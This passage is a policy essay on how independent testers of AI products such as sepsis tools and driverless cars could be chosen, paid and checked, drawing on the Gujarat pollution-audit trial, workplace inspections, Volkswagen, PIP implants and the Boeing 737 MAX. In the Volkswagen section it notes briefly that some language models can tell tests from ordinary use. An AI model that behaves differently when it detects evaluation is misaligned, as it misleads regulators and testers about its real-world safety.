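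A regulator could require tests like these before sale. The cars, the track and the dummy vehicles already exist, and repeating each situation 30 times would make the results much more reliable. If a car passed all 30 runs, a tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate in that situation was below about 10%. That guarantee is far too weak for a driverless car, but 30 runs would expose a system that regularly drives into roadworks.

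## Whether outside testers are independent, competent and numerous enough

A law that required outside tests would also have to specify who picks the tester and who pays. If the developer does both, the tester has a reason to be lenient, because the developer might not hire it again after a harsh report. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

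Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

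*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. They picked about half at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

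1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

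Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual arrangement, without telling the auditors beforehand. These are the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Auditor's report | Repeat measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New arrangement | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, the fabrication was fairly crude. Auditors reported airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, but repeat measurements found levels in that range at only 19%.

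In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm reported more violations at the plants where the fund paid it, so the trial attracting more honest auditors cannot fully explain the difference. This weakens the case for schemes that rely mainly on licensing reputable testers.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, puts the fall at 28%. Much of the fall came from a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reasons to think those extreme readings were genuine, however. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

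This pattern makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for plants far above the limit, and those were the plants that cleaned up. Accurate reports would probably have achieved little if nobody had acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, higher pay could just be extra profit for the auditor. Auditors who were rechecked but not randomly assigned would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

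Gujarat adopted a version of the scheme statewide in 2015, with software that assigns the auditors. According to 3ie, which funded the study, the new rules included random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

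The trial compared two ways of hiring outsiders. It did not compare outsiders with the plants' own staff, so it is not evidence that independent testing is better than developer testing. It does show that testers from a separate company can still produce unreliable results.

European notified bodies and commercial laboratories face the same basic incentive, since the manufacturer usually picks and pays them. The effect may well be smaller, because Gujarat's auditors competed on price and were barely supervised, while a large certification company has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in a market with few firms, but they think recent American history shows that even such markets need oversight.

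Rechecking AI test results would be harder than rechecking pollution measurements in one way, because everyone measures a pollutant by the same standard method, but two honest laboratories can get different results for a sepsis tool if they define sepsis differently. A regulator would have to set the protocol before it could call either result wrong. Rechecking would be easier in another way, because a frozen copy of a scan-reading program should give the same answers when a second team runs it on the same scans, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

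AI regulators would also have fewer tests to recheck. Suppose a laboratory falsifies 29% of its reports and the regulator rechecks a random 20%. The chance that any one report is false and also gets a recheck is 5.8% (0.29 × 0.20). The chance of catching at least one false report in a year with n reports is

1 − (1 − 0.058)ⁿ

With 50 reports it is about 95%, but with five it is 26%. A regulator that oversees a few large tests a year should therefore recheck most of them, at least in part.

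Random assignment requires several testers who can do the job. Many firms can sample waste water, but perhaps only two or three laboratories in a country could test a driverless car. A company would soon be assigned the same laboratory again, and the laboratory might be lenient in the hope of private consulting work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would suit driving systems.

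### Random safety inspections

Gujarat's trial measured pollution, but *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) examined whether outside checks prevent injuries. It compared 409 Californian workplaces that government inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones they had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection (95% interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

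The study was less like a randomised trial than its title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors had drawn the workplaces, so they had to find comparison firms themselves. For that reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the causal evidence as moderate.

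The same team later studied a national programme that assigned inspections by lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. According to Arnold Ventures, a funder of the work, the analysis the team had committed to in advance found that an inspection prevented only about 0.8 injuries over roughly four years, or 4%, and chance alone could produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Part of the gap between the estimates probably arises because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, and the smaller estimate does not correct for this.

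The US Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), which used its own randomised comparison, found no statistically significant effect, though it could not rule out a modest one. Inspections probably prevent some injuries, but fewer than the 2012 study suggested. They may still be worth having, because each cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury avoided even on the lower estimate, leaving out what employers spent.

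These inspectors visited workplaces that were already operating, and they could impose fines. The results support spot checks on AI products in use more directly than tests before sale. Johnson and colleagues also found that the programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better, and that inspecting the workplaces where the most injuries were expected would have achieved nearly as much. If outside testers are scarce, a regulator should probably send them first to the products that could hurt the most people.

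### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the tests. According to a violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while nobody steers, which hardly ever happens on a road.

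Volkswagen's software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected a test. In normal driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

An independent laboratory running the same procedure would have been fooled too. Neither the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) own tests of a few dozen cars a year nor the tests it required of manufacturers had revealed the problem. It was discovered after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three European diesels, including on the road. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by the California air regulator (CARB), credits this work with prompting the official investigation. Volkswagen admitted using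 the software in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation.

The university's independence helped, but using a different test mattered more. The group also did not need Volkswagen's permission to run the test, though it might have needed a vendor's permission to test hospital software.

An AI developer can get a misleading pass without intending to cheat. If engineers know that the official test uses a grey dummy crossing from the right at 5 km/h, they will practise on that case, and the system may become much better at it than at handling real pedestrians. Changing the dummy, its speed and its direction each time would protect against both deliberate and accidental tuning. Results can also mislead because some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

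### PIP and the missing sample

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP throughout the later years of the fraud.

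Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV maintained its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves. PIP's founder admitted that staff hid evidence of the fraud before TÜV's visits, which the company knew about in advance. The inspectors therefore saw a factory and paperwork prepared for them. Cutting open a few implants bought from a hospital supplier could have exposed the fraud.

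Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV should have done more. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reports that the European Court of Justice let certifiers rely on the manufacturer's data and found that TÜV was not responsible. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) more accurately describes the judgment as mainly clarifying what certifiers must do. The court found no general duty to examine devices or make surprise visits, but it required certifiers to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

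That rule gives a certifier little reason to look for evidence. A French court took a tougher view and thought a thorough inspection could have uncovered the fraud, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. The litigation was continuing in May 2023, when France's highest civil court ruled on appeals from several conflicting judgments. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the company's account.

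European law now requires occasional surprise audits. For AI, the equivalent of testing an implant bought from a supplier is testing the copy of the software that a hospital is running. A vendor could send the laboratory a newer version, or one set up for the test images. The tester can compare digital fingerprints of the vendor's copy and the hospital's, but should also check settings such as the alarm threshold.

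### The 737 MAX and the employee who saw the problem

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these authorised representatives acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them. They were technically strong but had little managerial or financial independence, in the terms used for software checking.

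One representative knew enough to spot part of the problem. In 2016 the representative raised concerns inside Boeing, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them to the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reports from a congressional investigation. Boeing did not change the design adequately in response. An outside tester might have needed months to learn enough to raise the same concerns, but would not have answered to a Boeing manager.

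Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. The company failed to classify the system as safety-critical, which helped it avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to the investigators quoted by Good Morning America. A developer that rates the danger of its own feature can avoid a strict test without breaking that test's rules. The car industry's standard addresses this by requiring its highest grade of independence for reviews of the hazard analysis.

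The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing's technical mistakes and lack of openness. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. The FAA's head at the time denied that the certification system was broken but agreed that it could improve.

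Congress kept delegation when it changed the law in December 2020, but it gave the FAA more control over who could act as a representative and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Abolishing delegation would have been difficult because the FAA has too few engineers to do all the work itself. AI regulators are likely to have the same problem, and it would be worse if they could not match AI companies' salaries.

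### How many testers there are

Hospitals are the most obvious outside testers of medical AI, since they have the patients' records and bear some of the consequences. A study in Health Affairs used 2023 survey answers from 2,425 American hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reports.

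The figures have since improved. In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI reported checking at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% reported checking all or most of them. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. The 2023 percentages seem to match the stricter "all or most" measure, so the rise was probably around 10 points for accuracy and 13 for bias, rather than the 20 and 30 points suggested by the "at least some" figures. Hospitals reported these results themselves, and "checked for accuracy" could mean anything from a proper study to a brief informal check.

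Some of this testing is not independent, because some hospitals are testing models they developed themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 54% of the hospitals used models they had built, and that these hospitals tested more often. Hospitals that bought models from their records supplier tested less often, although they had more need of an outside check.

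Small hospitals also lack patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs roughly

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 patients with the condition

A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year, 2% of them with sepsis, would take two and a half years to collect about 250 sepsis cases. By then the vendor might have replaced the model. Small hospitals would do better to pool their data or rely on a shared laboratory, though they would still need a short local check that the software reads their records correctly.

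In Europe, the number of notified bodies for medical devices grew from about 20 when the current Regulation took effect in May 2021 to about 50 in 2025, but manufacturers still commonly waited 13 to 18 months for a certificate. Requiring these bodies to run tests as well as read documents would lengthen the queue unless they hired more people. An organisation that judges hip implants well may know little about machine learning.

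The FDA's third-party review programme, which dates from the late 1990s, lets accredited firms review some 510(k) device submissions before the agency does. The FDA aims to decide within 30 days of receiving a firm's recommendation, but only a small share of submissions have used the programme, partly because the FDA often repeated the firm's review, which removed much of the benefit. The agency updated its guidance in November 2024 to make the reviews more consistent. The device maker still picks and pays the firm, as industrial plants in Gujarat used to do with their pollution auditors.

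### The dispute over health AI laboratories

In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of hospitals, universities and technology companies, proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". These would test health AI on data from many places, so that each hospital would not have to do it alone. Officials from the FDA and the government's health technology office helped write the proposal.

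The plan addressed a real shortage, but the likely laboratories were not neutral. Large academic hospitals have the data and experts, but many also build AI, invest in it or work with technology companies. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that established organisations could end up judging their smaller competitors. Start-ups also worried about the cost. Supporters could reply that hardly anyone else had the patients and skills to do the work.

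Both sides raised valid concerns, and better rules could have settled part of the dispute. A hospital that sells a sepsis tool should not test a rival's sepsis tool, but it could reasonably test software for reading X-rays. Regulators could also have an independent team run the tests on the hospital's computers. The hospital would then supply the data but not control the result.

In October 2025 the Trump administration's health department publicly distanced itself from CHAI, which the government had previously supported. By then the coalition had put more of its effort into standard summaries of AI products and into guidance for hospitals, written with the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor. The government had not required health AI to be tested in CHAI's laboratories before it was sold or used.

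### Rules for choosing and paying testers

The trial in Gujarat and the three failures suggest answers to five practical questions. The evidence for changing who chooses the testers, who pays them and who rechecks their work is stronger, because the trial tested those changes together, than the evidence for the advice on secrecy and disclosure, which comes mainly from individual scandals.

1. Who chooses the tester? The regulator should draw one at random from a list of qualified testers, after removing any that compete with the developer or have recently worked for it. If only two or three can do the job, they should alternate. A large buyer such as a national health service can choose its own tester, because it wants to know about faults before it pays.

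2. Who pays? Developers can pay into a common fund, which then pays a fixed price high enough for honest work. If a test cost $300,000, testing each of the 255 or so radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2025 would cost about $77 million, before any retests. A flat fee would be hard on start-ups, so the charge could rise with sales, with public money covering part of the cost for small firms.

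3. How much should the developer know beforehand? It should know the requirements, the pass mark and the general kinds of case, but not the exact patients or traffic situations. The tester should use fresh cases each time and take the product from ordinary supply where possible. American vehicle law makes full secrecy difficult, since manufacturers must be able to check that their own cars comply. A public procedure with randomly chosen speeds, positions and lighting might satisfy both needs, though a court could disagree.

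4. Who checks the tester? A different team, which does not depend on the tester for work, should repeat a random part of each important test. The regulator should also compare test results with what happens in use. If products from one laboratory keep failing in hospitals after good scores, the laboratory may be lenient or its test may be measuring the wrong thing. Either way, it should lose work until someone finds out which.

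5. Who sees the results? The regulator should get the raw results when the developer does, so that nobody can soften them first. Testers and the developer's own engineers also need a protected way to report concerns directly to the regulator. The public should see the scores for each named product and version, with no veto for the developer, as in the London eye-screening study. A short delay is reasonable if publishing a fault would let someone exploit it before the developer can fix it.

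These rules would cost more than letting each developer hire a laboratory, and setting them up for every product at once would be slow. A regulator could start with a few types of product that can cause serious harm and that several laboratories already know how to test, such as eye-screening software or automatic braking. It could randomly choose which developers enter the new system first, as Gujarat did with its plants, to learn whether the extra independence changes the results.
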